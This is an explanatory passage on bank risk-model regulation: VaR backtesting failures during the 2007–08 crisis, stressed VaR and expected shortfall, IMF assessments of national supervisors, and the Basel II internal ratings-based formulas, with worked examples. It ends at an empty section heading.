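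According to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, the Swiss bank UBS had 16 exceptions in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998. A correct model would average fewer than one per quarter. Daily testing had not revealed the model's weakness in the previous nine years, and then the exceptions in one quarter put UBS well into the red zone. Credit Suisse reported seven exceptions in the same quarter and announced that it would revise its models to assume higher correlations between assets.

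UBS had another 11 exceptions in the first half of the second quarter of 2008. UBS (2008) attributed them largely to an unprecedented fall in credit spreads (the extra interest that borrowers pay over the rate on safer debt) and to assets that no longer moved together as they had before. That sounds like the innocent explanation in the Committee's list, but UBS also acknowledged that its VaR had not accurately captured how the risks of some positions, particularly credit positions, were related. It then modelled credit spreads in more detail, which was the main reason the investment bank's ten-day VaR rose from SFr299 million at the end of March to SFr388 million at the end of June.

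From January 2008, UBS also moved illiquid US mortgage positions out of the trading book for regulatory purposes, which removed them from VaR and the backtest. In the second quarter it took certain student loan securities out of the backtest as well. The reason was sound, since daily results mean little when an asset has no active market. But the student loan business lost $454 million that quarter, mostly on these securities, and a backtest without them could not show whether the model had captured their risk.

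Exceptions were also a poor guide to which banks would fail. Lehman Brothers reported three exceptions in the third quarter of 2007, about as many as a correct model would produce at Lehman's 95% confidence level. It collapsed a year later. *Exceptions to the rule* concluded that exceptions could not predict bank failures or distress. The test covers daily trading losses, but a bank can also fail because of bad loans, illiquid assets or the loss of its funding.

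### Relief after March 2020

When the pandemic caused violent price movements in March 2020, many banks had exceptions at the same time. The rules would have raised their capital requirements just as supervisors wanted them to keep lending and trading. In April the ECB temporarily lowered the part of the multiplier that it sets at its discretion, to offset the increase caused by exceptions. European Union legislators then allowed supervisors to disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from flaws in the model.

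There was a good case for relief, because a higher requirement in the middle of a crisis may force banks to sell assets, which pushes prices down further and causes more losses. But exceptions at many banks at once do not show that all the models were sound, since the banks may share a weakness, such as reliance on several calm years of data. Relief can also weaken a bank's incentive to prepare for a crisis, as waivers could have done under precommitment.

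The Basel Committee's current standard allows this kind of relief only in extraordinary circumstances that affect the whole financial system. Supervisors may then let trading desks keep using their models if the banks adapt the models to the new market conditions as quickly as practicable.

Supervisors sometimes apply the penalty even when markets are turbulent. In the second quarter of 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, the largest US banks had more exceptions than in any quarter since 2021. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reports that JP Morgan had to hold billions of dollars more in capital for market risk as a result. US banks' trading revenues reached a record in the same quarter, so banks can have many exceptions even when their trading is very profitable.

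### Stressed value-at-risk

The crisis also showed that the capital required under the trading models was far too low. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2011), which updated rules agreed in 2009, states that most banks' trading losses had significantly exceeded the minimum capital requirement. Banks had to apply the changes by the end of 2011.

The main fix was stressed VaR. The bank calculates VaR for the portfolio it holds today using data from a year in which that portfolio would have made large losses, then adds the result to the ordinary capital requirement. Suppose the one-day VaR of the example portfolio is €1.4 million with recent data and €4 million with data from the crisis. Scaled to ten days and multiplied by 3, the two figures come to €13.3 million and €37.9 million, so the bank needs about €51 million of capital instead of €13.3 million.

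The stressed figure stays high when markets are calm, which addresses the slow reaction that the exceptions had exposed. However, nobody can backtest it in the usual way, because it estimates what the portfolio would lose if a bad year came back, and most days do not come from such a year. In the example, almost three quarters of the capital requirement now depends on the stressed figure. The supervisor has to judge instead whether the bank picked a bad enough year and whether the data fit its present positions.

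The Committee also added a charge for the risk that a bond issuer defaults or that its credit rating falls, a risk that ordinary VaR had captured badly. It was not satisfied that any existing model was adequate for securitised products, which are securities backed by pools of loans, so banks had to use the standardised charges for most of them. Banks also had to update their market data at least monthly and use hypothetical results for validation.

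### Expected shortfall and why it is harder to test

Stressed VaR still does not reflect the size of the losses on the worst days. The current standard therefore bases the capital requirement on expected shortfall, the average loss on a set percentage of days, those with the worst results. In the earlier example of 300 days, expected shortfall for the worst 1% of days is the average of the three largest losses, €1.93 million, compared with a VaR of €1.4 million. If the largest loss were €20 million, VaR would not change, but expected shortfall would rise to €7.86 million.

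The standard calculates expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of days instead of the worst 1%. Under a bell curve, this gives almost the same figure as VaR at 99%, about 2.34 standard deviations compared with 2.33. Expected shortfall rises above VaR when extreme losses are more common than the bell curve implies.

This sensitivity to extreme losses makes expected shortfall harder to backtest. A VaR backtest counts the days when the loss exceeds VaR, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of each count whatever the shape of the losses. Expected shortfall is an average over rare days, so a single day's loss can't show whether the estimate was right. In a year of 250 trading days, the worst 2.5% is about six days. If five of them bring losses of €2 million each and the sixth a loss of €20 million, the average is €5 million, but it would be €2 million without the sixth day.

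To decide whether €5 million is surprisingly high, the supervisor would need to know how often very large losses should happen, which is the part of the model most in doubt. O'Brien and Szerszen note that expected shortfall needs a larger sample than VaR to reach the same accuracy. Before the crisis, their estimates of expected shortfall from the banks' past results were reasonably close to the average loss on exception days, but during the crisis they were imprecise and too low.

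The Committee responded by basing capital on expected shortfall but testing models on VaR. Banks still backtest one-day VaR at 99%, and the number of exceptions changes the multiplier on expected shortfall. This keeps a simple test with known error rates, but it checks only how often losses exceed VaR. A model can have the right number of exceptions and still badly underestimate the losses beyond VaR, which expected shortfall is supposed to measure.

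### Tests for individual trading desks

A single count for the whole bank can also hide a bad model on one desk, because gains elsewhere may offset its losses. The Basel Committee's current standard therefore requires each trading desk to qualify separately. A desk must move to the standardised approach if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at 99% confidence, or more than 30 at 97.5%. A day usually also counts as an exception if the bank cannot calculate the desk's result or its VaR.

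Both limits are nearly five times the number of exceptions that a correct model would average. This leniency makes desks with correct models less likely to fail by chance. If a bank had 50 such desks and each failed at five exceptions, about five would fail every year. But lenient limits also let some seriously faulty models pass. A desk whose 99% VaR covers only 95% of days has about a 52% chance of staying within the limit of 12, although it may still exceed the second limit.

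The profit-and-loss attribution test measures how closely a bank's risk model matches the systems its traders use to value their positions. The risk model is usually simpler because it has to revalue the whole portfolio under many possible price movements. The bank calculates two daily results for each desk, both with the previous day's positions held unchanged. The hypothetical result uses the traders' systems, and the risk-theoretical result uses the risk model's valuation methods and risk factors. A large difference means that the risk model omits something important or values positions too crudely.

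Suppose a desk owns company bonds and has bet against government bonds to cancel its interest rate risk. If the risk model values the company bonds as though they were government bonds, it will show almost no daily profit or loss. The traders' systems will show gains and losses as the companies' credit spreads change. A backtest might reveal that the desk loses more than its VaR, but the attribution test also points to the model's omission of credit spreads as the reason.

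The test compares the two results over 250 days in two ways. The Spearman correlation measures how well the two methods agree when each is used to rank the days from worst result to best, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic compares how often results of different sizes occur. For each level of profit or loss, the bank calculates the share of days with a result at or below it under each method, and the statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any level.

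| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | Consequence for the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | Keeps its model |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | Keeps its model with a capital surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | Standardised approach |

A desk that has lost the right to use its model can regain it only when it is back in the green zone and has met the limits on exceptions over the past 12 months. At least 10% of the bank's market risk requirement must also come from desks that qualify, or the bank loses the right to use any trading models.

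Unlike a count of exceptions, the attribution test draws on every day of the year, not just a few large losses, so it can find a missing risk before that risk causes serious damage. But it uses price changes that have already happened, so it does not test whether the model predicts how large future changes could be, and the desk's backtest has to do that.

Comparing a model with daily results also does not test whether the traders' own prices are right. If a security rarely trades, the bank may have to estimate its value, and a risk model that reproduces a mistaken estimate will pass. The standard partly addresses this problem by requiring separate capital for risk factors that lack enough evidence from real prices.

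## IMF assessments of national supervisors since 1997

A backtest protects depositors and taxpayers only if the supervisor understands the result and acts on it. This matters to other countries too, because a bank's collapse can do damage abroad, as Herstatt's did. But a government that wants its banks to grow may prefer a lenient supervisor, and outsiders cannot easily see how strict a supervisor is in private. In September 1997 the Basel Committee issued the Core Principles, a standard for supervisors. Two years later the IMF and the World Bank launched the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), in which outside assessors use this standard to judge national supervisors.

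### What the Core Principles require

The Basel Committee's *Core Principles Methodology* (2006) listed the original 25 principles. There are now 29, most recently revised in April 2024. According to the IMF's *2024 Revised Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision*, the revision drew on the turmoil of March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed and UBS had to take over Credit Suisse. It therefore paid attention to whether supervisors act in time and follow through.

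The Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) applies to all banks in all countries, but the Committee expects its members to apply its capital standards only to internationally active banks. The first 13 principles cover the supervisor's own powers and conduct, and the other 16 cover the rules it sets for banks.

A supervisor must be free from interference by the government or the banks. Its head serves a minimum term, and the government can dismiss the head early only on grounds such as misconduct or a reason specified in law, which it must publish. The law must protect staff from lawsuits over actions taken in good faith. The supervisor also needs enough money to keep up with the banks, so the criteria cover pay, training, technology and travel.

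Principle 1 requires the supervisor to have full access to a bank's board, staff and records, and the power to order changes, impose sanctions and revoke the bank's licence. Principle 11 requires it to use such powers before a bank breaches its minimum requirements. National law must guard against undue delay while leaving the supervisor some discretion. Assessors have to check both principles, because a supervisor may have strong powers but be reluctant to use them.

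A supervisor that approves internal models for calculating capital must be able to judge whether their results reasonably reflect the risks, attach conditions to its approval, and withdraw it. A bank also needs approval to stop using a model, which makes it harder to drop one that has begun to produce unwelcome figures. Another principle requires independent validation of any model a bank uses to measure risk, whether or not it affects capital, and requires the bank's board to understand the model's limits.

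Under these criteria, assessors examine how the supervisor handles models. The criteria do not require them to recalculate a bank's figures, so an assessment could easily miss a flawed model that a supervisor approved after following sound procedures.

### The four grades

Assessors grade each principle separately, using a list of essential criteria:

| Grade | When assessors give it |
|---|---|
| Compliant | The country meets all the essential criteria that apply to it, without significant deficiencies |
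| Largely compliant | There are only minor shortcomings, and no material risk remains unaddressed |
| Materially non-compliant | There are severe shortcomings despite formal rules, and supervision has clearly been ineffective, practice is weak, or the authority may be unable to comply |
| Non-compliant | The country has not put the principle into practice in any substantive way, has failed several essential criteria, or has manifestly ineffective supervision |

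The Committee acknowledges that the gap between the two middle grades is wide. It wants to force assessors to make a clear statement, even when the choice is difficult.

The same grade can mean different things in different countries. A country with many large, complex banks has to do more to be graded "compliant" than one with a few simple savings banks. A country can also ask to be graded on additional criteria, which describe best practice, and the 2024 revision made several of these essential. A supervisor's grade could therefore fall even if its supervision had not deteriorated.

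For these reasons the Committee warns against comparing countries by counting their grades and tells readers to rely on the assessors' comments instead. Supervisors still publish the counts. Manila Bulletin's *BSP gets positive assessment on Basel core principles* (2020) quotes the Philippine central bank's announcement that it was compliant or largely compliant with 27 principles and materially non-compliant with two, because of gaps in legislation. The figure of 27 combines the principles it fully met with those it only largely met.

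### How an assessment proceeds

The IMF first decides whether to conduct a full assessment with grades or a narrower review without them. It considers whether the standard or the country's financial system has changed, and how long ago the last graded assessment took place. The IMF's *Austria* (2026) covers only the supervision of smaller banks and draws on a 2025 assessment of the whole euro area.

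The country's authorities then assess themselves against the principles. Under the official format, reproduced in Better Regulation (2024), they should send this self-assessment well in advance, along with the relevant laws and regulations. The assessors use it as a starting point but reach their own grades.

The Basel Committee recommends that each country be assessed from at least two perspectives, ideally by two outside experts with strong supervisory backgrounds. The assessors meet supervisors, ministries, bankers and auditors during their visits. They should also see internal guidelines and, where possible, the supervisor's assessments of individual banks. Confidentiality laws can prevent this, although the Committee reports that assessors and authorities can often find a solution. If the authorities withhold information, the assessors should record how this may have affected their judgement.

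A separate part of the FSAP estimates how the financial system would cope with severe shocks. The IMF's *Portugal* (2026) covers the banks' solvency and liquidity, weaknesses in particular sectors, and the links through which trouble could spread. In a solvency stress test, analysts assume a shock such as a deep recession and estimate how much capital the banks would have left.

Errors in the banks' own models can carry over into such a test. Suppose a bank has €6 billion of capital and €100 billion of loans. If its internal model gives the loans an average risk weight of 50%, its capital is 12% of risk-weighted assets, and a loss of €3 billion reduces this to about 6%. With a standardised weight of 100%, the same loss would reduce the ratio from 6% to about 3%. If the model's weight is too low and the analysts accept it, the bank will look safer than it is both before and after the shock.

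At the end of its last visit, the team gives the authorities its recommendations in a confidential document. The IMF's Executive Board, which represents the member countries, later discusses a summary report on the country's financial stability. According to the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)*, countries normally allow publication of this report but can refuse. A detailed assessment against the Core Principles may appear separately, with the grades, the recommended actions and the authorities' reply.

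### Which countries must take part

Participation was voluntary until September 2010, when the IMF made stability assessments mandatory every five years for 25 jurisdictions with systemically important financial sectors, meaning those whose troubles could spread widely. It raised the number to 29 in 2013. Under the IMF's *2021 FSAP Review*, the managing director chooses which members must be assessed, in consultation with the Executive Board. Assessments are now mandatory for 47 members, every five years for 32 of them and every ten for the other 15. Other countries can volunteer.

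However, the IMF states that graded assessments against the Core Principles are voluntary for every country, including the 47 on the list. Those 47 must accept an examination of their financial stability, but they can decline a graded assessment of their supervisor, where the handling of bank models gets the closest attention. The IMF expected members of the Basel Committee to request grades under the 2024 version of the principles, since they have committed themselves to its standards.

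### The 2025 verdicts on model supervision

The euro area did accept a graded assessment. *Euro Area* (Narain, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) examines the ECB and the national supervisors that work with it. Narain, Nelson and colleagues describe a highly capable and independent supervisor that has made internal models one of its priorities. They found its assessments in that area thorough and effective in improving the banks' risk management.

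But model approval was also one of the areas where staff were under the most pressure. The ECB had decided not to increase its total headcount after 2023, except for new or expanded tasks, and more than half of the national authorities could not supply all the staff they had promised. Narain and colleagues recommended simplifying model approval and concentrating it on the larger risks. They also noted that intensive supervision produced so many findings that supervisors had difficulty following them all up. The ECB had begun to escalate unresolved problems more actively, but it had rarely used its own enforcement tools outside climate-related risk.

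The IMF's *Canada* (2025) calls Canadian banking supervision mature and well-functioning, but recommends deeper and more frequent on-site reviews, notably of banks' risk models. The Canadian supervisor replied that it would consider the advice, "mindful of the resilience evident in the Canadian financial system".

Advice like this can help a supervisor argue for more staff or plan its inspections. It is much weaker evidence of how good banks' models are, because supervisors can miss a bad model even when they inspect it thoroughly, and a bank they seldom inspect may have a good one.

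### The record before the financial crisis

In August 2006 the IMF published an update of its assessment of Ireland. The update, *Ireland* (2006), found that the financial sector had continued to perform well and that the outlook for 2006 and 2007 was very strong, though some economic risks could affect the quality of the banks' assets. According to the IMF's *Public Information Notice*, the Executive Board welcomed the report and its finding that the sector's soundness indicators were generally strong.

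The IMF had noticed some of the danger. Its annual report on the Irish economy that year, *Ireland*, called rapid credit growth a vulnerability. The Irish regulator had also raised the risk weight on mortgages large relative to the value of the home, in line with the FSAP team's advice. But central bank officials pointed to recent stress tests in which the major lenders had enough capital for a range of shocks. The Board thought the construction industry would probably shrink smoothly, though it could not rule out an abrupt correction.

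The correction was abrupt, and in September 2008 the Irish government guaranteed most of its main banks' liabilities. In late 2010 it had to borrow from the IMF and other European countries. The IMF's assessors had identified a real risk but badly underestimated it. Soundness indicators tend to look good late in a property boom, because borrowers in difficulty can still sell or refinance. Stress test results are also reassuring only if the shocks tested are at least as severe as those that happen.

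The United States was the IMF's largest shareholder and home to the mortgage market where the crisis began, but it did not take part in the FSAP's first decade and had no assessment before the crisis. In November 2008 the G20 countries, including the United States, committed to undergo an FSAP. The IMF completed the first US assessment in 2010.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which is separate from IMF management, concluded in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) that the IMF had given few clear warnings of the crisis. It attributed this partly to groupthink, inadequate analysis and a belief that large advanced economies were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. The IMF had often endorsed the American approach to finance, and its views tended to match those of the Federal Reserve. Compulsory participation dealt with the missing assessments,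 but it could not ensure that assessors would disagree with a powerful and respected supervisor.

*IMF Financial Surveillance* (2019), by the same office, found that the IMF's work had improved substantially since the crisis but was uneven in quality and impact. It also criticised the fixed schedule for large financial centres for using up resources that could have gone to other vulnerable countries.

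### Whether better grades go with sounder banks

If the Core Principles describe good supervision and assessors grade it accurately, banks should be sounder in countries with better grades. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2011), in *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness*, tested this with data on more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They measured soundness with the Z-score, which compares a bank's cushion against losses with the variability of its profits:

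*Z = (return on assets + equity ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets*

A bank whose return on assets averages 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and whose equity is 7% of its assets has a Z-score of 16. Its return would have to fall 16 standard deviations below its average to wipe out the equity. If the standard deviation were 2%, the Z-score would be 4.

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache found no robust link between a country's overall compliance and its banks' Z-scores, and none for the individual parts of the standard. The result was the same when they used a Z-score for each banking system as a whole. The IMF had published an earlier version as a working paper, *Basel Core Principles and Bank Risk* (2010), with the usual notice that working papers do not represent its views.

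An earlier paper, *Banking on the Principles* (Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel, 2008), found a partial link. The rating agency Moody's gave banks better financial strength ratings in countries that complied with the principles on information, which require banks to keep proper records and regularly publish accurate accounts. Compliance with the other principles had no robust effect. A rating agency depends on published accounts, so it may reward disclosure partly because disclosure makes banks easier to rate. But the 2008 paper found broadly similar results with Z-scores, although the larger study did not confirm those results.

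Other researchers also disagree about whether compliance with the Basel Core Principles has measurable benefits. In *Does Compliance with Basel Core Principles Bring Any Measurable Benefits?* (2006), Richard Podpiera found that banks in countries with better compliance had fewer bad loans and narrower interest margins, after allowing for economic development. Ayadi, Ben Naceur, Casu and Quinn, in *Does Basel compliance matter for bank performance?* (2016), found no connection between compliance and how efficiently banks operate.

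Supervision may still make a difference despite the lack of a link. An index built from grades compares countries in a way the Basel Committee warns against. A country may also tighten supervision because its banks are fragile, which would hide some of the benefit. And the Z-score, like value-at-risk, makes a bank look safe after several calm years. Even so, good grades are poor evidence that a country's banks are sound. The Committee cautions that supervision cannot guarantee that banks will not fail.

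### What the IMF can do about a rich country

The IMF can make reforms a condition of its loans, but this puts no pressure on a rich country that does not need to borrow. The IMF gained this power over Ireland only after the collapse. The documents gathered for the Irish parliament's banking inquiry include the IMF's eleventh review of the loan programme, from October 2013 (Oireachtas, 2016).

A country on the mandatory list must undergo the stability assessment as part of the regular consultations that Article IV of the IMF's founding treaty requires of every member. The IMF draws attention to long delays by publishing a list of members whose consultations or mandatory stability assessments are more than 18 months overdue (IMF 2026). But a country is free to reject the advice it receives from an assessment.

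The IMF then has to rely on persuasion, publicity and pressure from other governments, including through the Financial Stability Board, which follows up some of its findings. In a review of the programme, IMF directors noted that countries had implemented most FSAP recommendations, but that political constraints and technical disagreements had hindered others. Counting recommendations may overstate progress, since a government can adopt the easy ones and leave the difficult ones undone.

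Some disagreements with the IMF's assessments are legitimate. Mondaq's *IMF publishes 2025 Financial System Stability Assessment for Canada* argues that the IMF's proposals for a more independent supervisor do not fit Canada's parliamentary democracy. It also argues that Canada need not rewrite its rules on banks' dealings with related parties merely to match an international standard.

Other assessments found gaps that countries had had years to close. The IMF's *Switzerland* (2025), published two years after the end of Credit Suisse, describes significant legal gaps that limit the Swiss supervisor's ability to intervene early and enforce its decisions. In the euro area, Narain and colleagues found that several problems from the 2018 assessment remained, including the ECB's limited power to impose sanctions. The European Union also had not corrected its earlier departures from the Basel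 capital standards, and its latest banking law had added new ones.

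## Basel II and models of loan losses from 2004

The supervisors the IMF assesses must judge models of ordinary loans as well as trading models. The Basel Committee's *Credit Risk Modelling* (1999) noted that most banks' loan books were much larger than their trading books, so an error in measuring credit risk was more likely than one in measuring trading risk to distort the assessment of a bank's overall soundness. Losses on loans can also build up unnoticed, because banks do not revalue most loans at market prices.

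The 1988 Accord gave loans to all companies the same risk weight, so a bank needed as much capital to lend to a sound company as to a shaky one. The Committee hoped that models would bring capital closer to the real risk and leave banks less room to cut their capital requirements without cutting their risk. The Basel Committee's *Range of Practice in Banks’ Internal Rating Systems* adds that a bank's own ratings may draw on customer information that outside rating agencies usually cannot get. The Committee also expected that basing requirements on these ratings would encourage better risk management across the industry. As with trading models, banks that could show their risks were low would be rewarded with lower capital requirements.

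In 1999 the Committee did not think the banks' models were ready. It had surveyed 20 large banks in 10 countries, and none had a working programme for backtesting its estimates of unexpected loan losses. It also cited a study that ran two common types of model on portfolios of international bonds over ten years. Losses exceeded the predicted limits several times as often as they should have.

Basel II, the revised Accord of June 2004, was a compromise. Under its internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank estimates the risk of each borrower and loan, and the Committee's formula turns the estimates into a capital requirement. By contrast, a bank with an approved trading model itself calculates the possible loss on the whole portfolio.

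### The bank's three estimates

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) defines the estimates that a bank may supply:

- Probability of default (PD) is the average percentage of borrowers in a rating grade that default within a year.
- Loss given default (LGD) is the percentage of the exposure that the bank loses if the borrower defaults.
- Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would owe at that point, including money it has yet to draw from a credit line.

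A borrower is in default when it is more than 90 days late on a material payment, or when the bank thinks it is unlikely to pay in full unless the bank seizes collateral. The loss includes the cost of collecting the debt and of waiting for the money.

Multiplying the three estimates gives the expected loss. If a bank has €100 billion of loans with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45%, it should expect to lose €450 million in an average year.

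For loans to companies, Basel II offered a foundation version and an advanced version of the approach:

| Input | Foundation | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | Bank estimates | Bank estimates |
| Loss given default | Regulators fix | Bank estimates |
| Exposure at default | Regulators fix the method | Bank estimates |
| Maturity | Generally 2.5 years | Bank calculates from the loan's terms |
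| Formula, correlations and confidence level | Regulators fix | Regulators fix |

Retail loans, such as mortgages and credit cards, have no foundation version, and the bank estimates PD, LGD and EAD itself. The chapter on risk components in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* sets the current foundation values for LGD at 45% for unsecured senior loans to financial firms and 40% for those to other companies. Under the same chapter, banks can no longer use the advanced version for certain borrowers.

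### The formula for corporate loans

The capital requirement for each euro of exposure, K, is:

*K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b)*

*risk-weighted assets = 12.5 × K × EAD*

N(x) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 falls below x. G does the reverse, turning that probability back into x.

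The formula assumes that a company defaults when the value of its assets falls below what it owes. G(PD) is how far below average that value would have to fall, in standard deviations. For a PD of 1%, it is about 2.33.

Part of any fall comes from the company's own troubles and part from the economy, which affects every borrower at once. The correlation R measures how strongly companies depend on the economy. The term √R × G(0.999) represents an economy so bad that a worse one should occur only once in a thousand years. N then converts the result into the share of borrowers that would default in such a year.

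Multiplying this share by LGD gives the loss in the bad year. The formula subtracts PD × LGD, the expected loss, because provisions should already cover it.

The last part adjusts for the loan's maturity M, in years. A longer loan leaves more time for the borrower's finances to deteriorate, even if it does not default within the year. The adjustment equals 1 for a one-year loan, and its size depends on b:

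*b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²*

This makes the adjustment proportionally larger for safer borrowers, because they have more room to deteriorate. The factor of 12.5 then converts the requirement into risk-weighted assets, as it does for trading.

The Committee made R depend on PD as well. For large companies it is very nearly:

*R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD)*

R therefore falls from 24% for the safest companies to 12% for the riskiest, whose defaults depend more on their own problems. The Committee based these values on default data from supervisors in the Group of Ten countries, and it lowered R by up to four percentage points for smaller companies.

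For retail loans, the Basel Committee worked backwards to find correlations that roughly reproduced supervisors' records of past losses and the capital that large banks had calculated they needed. So even some of the numbers that regulators fixed came partly from banks' internal calculations.

### Halving the probability of default

The table applies the formula to a loan with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years.

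| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Share of borrowers defaulting in the bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in the bad year (× 45%) | 6.31% | 4.40% |
| Less expected loss | 0.45% | 0.23% |
| Unexpected loss | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| Maturity adjustment | × 1.26 | × 1.33 |
| Capital requirement K | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight (× 12.5) | 92% | 70% |

The Basel Committee's *Application guidance* gives official risk weights of 82.06% and 61.88% for a loss given default (LGD) of 40%. Scaled up to an LGD of 45%, these come to the same 92% and 70%.

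On €100 billion of such loans, the bank needs about €7.4 billion of capital if it estimates PD at 1% and €5.6 billion if it estimates 0.5%. Halving the estimate cuts the requirement by only about a quarter because the formula assigns safer companies a stronger dependence on the economy and a larger maturity adjustment.

The requirement is even more sensitive to LGD. The two are proportional, so halving the LGD estimate halves the capital. The formula converts an average PD into one for a terrible year, but it has no such step for LGD. Losses on defaulted loans also tend to be larger in a recession, when collateral is worth less, so the Committee considered adding a conversion for LGD. It decided that banks' methods were still changing too much for a single formula. A bank using the advanced version must therefore make its own estimate of LGD in a downturn, which gives it more freedom over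 LGD than over any other estimate.

Another simplification is that the capital required for a loan does not depend on what else the bank owns. The Committee thought that accounting for the whole portfolio would be too complex for most banks and supervisors. It calibrated the formula for well-diversified banks, so a bank that lends mostly to one industry gets the same requirement for each loan as a bank that lends to many. Supervisors are supposed to deal with the extra risk from concentrated lending separately.

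### One default rate a year

A trading model makes about 250 predictions a year that a supervisor can compare with results. A probability-of-default (PD) model predicts a default rate over a year, so each grade produces only one result annually. The Basel Committee concluded in 1999 that a similar test of credit models would take an "impractical number of years".

Having thousands of borrowers helps less than it might seem, because the same economy affects them all. Under the formula's assumptions, a large portfolio with a true PD of 1% has a default rate below 0.5% in about half of all years. A few very bad years raise the average to 1%. A bank with no such year in its records could in good faith estimate a PD of 0.5% and reduce its capital by a quarter.

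The chapter on minimum requirements in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* includes rules meant to limit this problem. PD must be a long-run average, based on at least five years of data from at least one source. LGD and EAD estimates for loans to companies need at least seven years. The bank must use a longer record if it has a relevant one, and the data for PD should include a representative mix of good and bad years. But five or seven years can easily pass without a serious recession, and the bank then has to judge what a bad year would have looked like.

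Banks must also add a margin of conservatism to their estimates, and the margin must be larger when the data are poor and the likely errors are greater. If a bank estimates a PD of 0.7% but thinks the true figure could well be 1%, it might use 1%. But the bank has to estimate how wrong it could be from the same short record.

The Committee chose the 99.9% confidence level partly to allow for errors in the banks' estimates. Like the multiplier of 3 for trading models, this allowance does little to protect against a bank that understates its figures.

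### Borrowers that almost never default

The problem is worst for loans to governments, banks and large companies. Suppose a bank has lent to 100 large companies for five years and none has defaulted. If their true PD were 0.05%, the chance of seeing no defaults would be about 78%. If it were 0.5%, the chance would still be about 8%, even if the companies' defaults were independent of one another. The record therefore does not rule out either PD, but with an LGD of 45%, a PD of 0.05% gives a risk weight of about 20% and a PD of 0.5% gives one of about 70%.

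A lack of defaults does not automatically disqualify a portfolio from the IRB approach. The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) suggests several ways to make up for it. A bank can combine similar grades, such as its three safest, so that each estimate uses data from more borrowers. It can also use the upper end of the plausible range for PD when the estimate is too unreliable. In the example, the highest PD that gives at least a 5% chance of no defaults is about 0.6%.

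A bank can also pool its default records with those of other banks. This adds borrowers, and it adds years if the other banks have longer records. The bank must show that the others rate borrowers comparably. Pooling helps less if all the banks collected their data during the same period of few defaults.

Supervisors and banks can also compare the estimates with credit agencies' ratings, expert opinion, or the extra interest that investors demand on a company's bonds. As in the 1994 test of trading models, agreement would not prove the estimates right. The Committee warned in 1999 that checks against market prices assume that those prices reflect the risk accurately.

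Some banks buy their models or data from outside firms, which may keep parts of their methods secret. The Committee allows this if the bank understands the product well and makes up for the missing details with other checks, such as testing it on the bank's own borrowers.

Regulators also set minimums for PD and LGD that do not depend on any data. The current standard requires a PD of at least 0.05% and, in the advanced version, an LGD of at least 25% for unsecured loans to companies. A PD of 0.05% with an LGD of 40% gives a risk weight of 17%, or about €1.4 million of capital for a €100 million loan. The minimums do not apply to loans to governments, even though government defaults are among the rarest and the estimates are among the hardest to check.

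Even with these measures, nobody can check the final capital figure against experience. A long record can show whether the average PD was about right, but capital depends on losses in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years. The supervisor has to rely on the Committee's formula and correlations to estimate losses in such a year, and on the quality of the bank's methods for the rest.

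### Using the same estimates to make loans

Since so little can be learned from results, the Committee also tries to give banks a reason to want accurate estimates. A bank's ratings and its estimates of default and loss must play "an essential role" in how it approves loans, manages risk and allocates capital internally. The Committee does not accept a system that exists only to calculate the regulatory requirement. To qualify, a bank must also have used a broadly compliant rating system for at least three years.

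This rule, known as the use test, makes a low estimate costly. Suppose the true PD of the €100 billion of loans is 1%, but the bank uses 0.5%. It needs €1.8 billion less capital, which saves it about €127 million a year if capital costs seven percentage points more than debt. If it also uses the lower PD to set interest rates, it will undercharge for expected losses by €225 million a year. Loan officers may also approve borrowers they should have refused. People inside the bank then have a reason to complain about the estimate.

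However, the bank does not have to use the same figures for every purpose. The price of a ten-year loan should reflect the chance of default over ten years, while the capital formula uses the chance over one year. The bank may also want to use an average LGD for pricing, although the formula requires a downturn LGD. The Committee accepts such differences if the bank documents them and can show that they are reasonable.

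The supervisor then has to decide which differences have a good explanation. The Basel Committee lists warning signs, such as poorer data behind the regulatory figures than behind the internal ones, or a rating system designed to produce artificially low requirements. But it leaves much to supervisors' judgement, and a bank does not automatically fail the test if it doesn't use the estimates in one process. A bank could therefore keep a more favourable set of figures for its regulator if it could make the differences sound reasonable, much as the Chicago Fed had feared with trading models.

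The use test also fails to detect an estimate that is too low if the bank itself believes it. After several good years, its managers may believe that the share of borrowers who default in a year will never again reach 1%. They will then use the same mistaken figure to approve loans, set interest rates and calculate capital, and the bank will pass the test.

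## How supervisors approve, restrict and withdraw models

The use test is one of many conditions a bank must meet before its supervisor lets it calculate capital with its own model. Most of the others concern the people and systems around the model, because a supervisor can check those long before there are enough results to judge the model itself. Approval also comes in degrees, and the supervisor can later tighten its terms or withdraw it.

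### One application from start to finish

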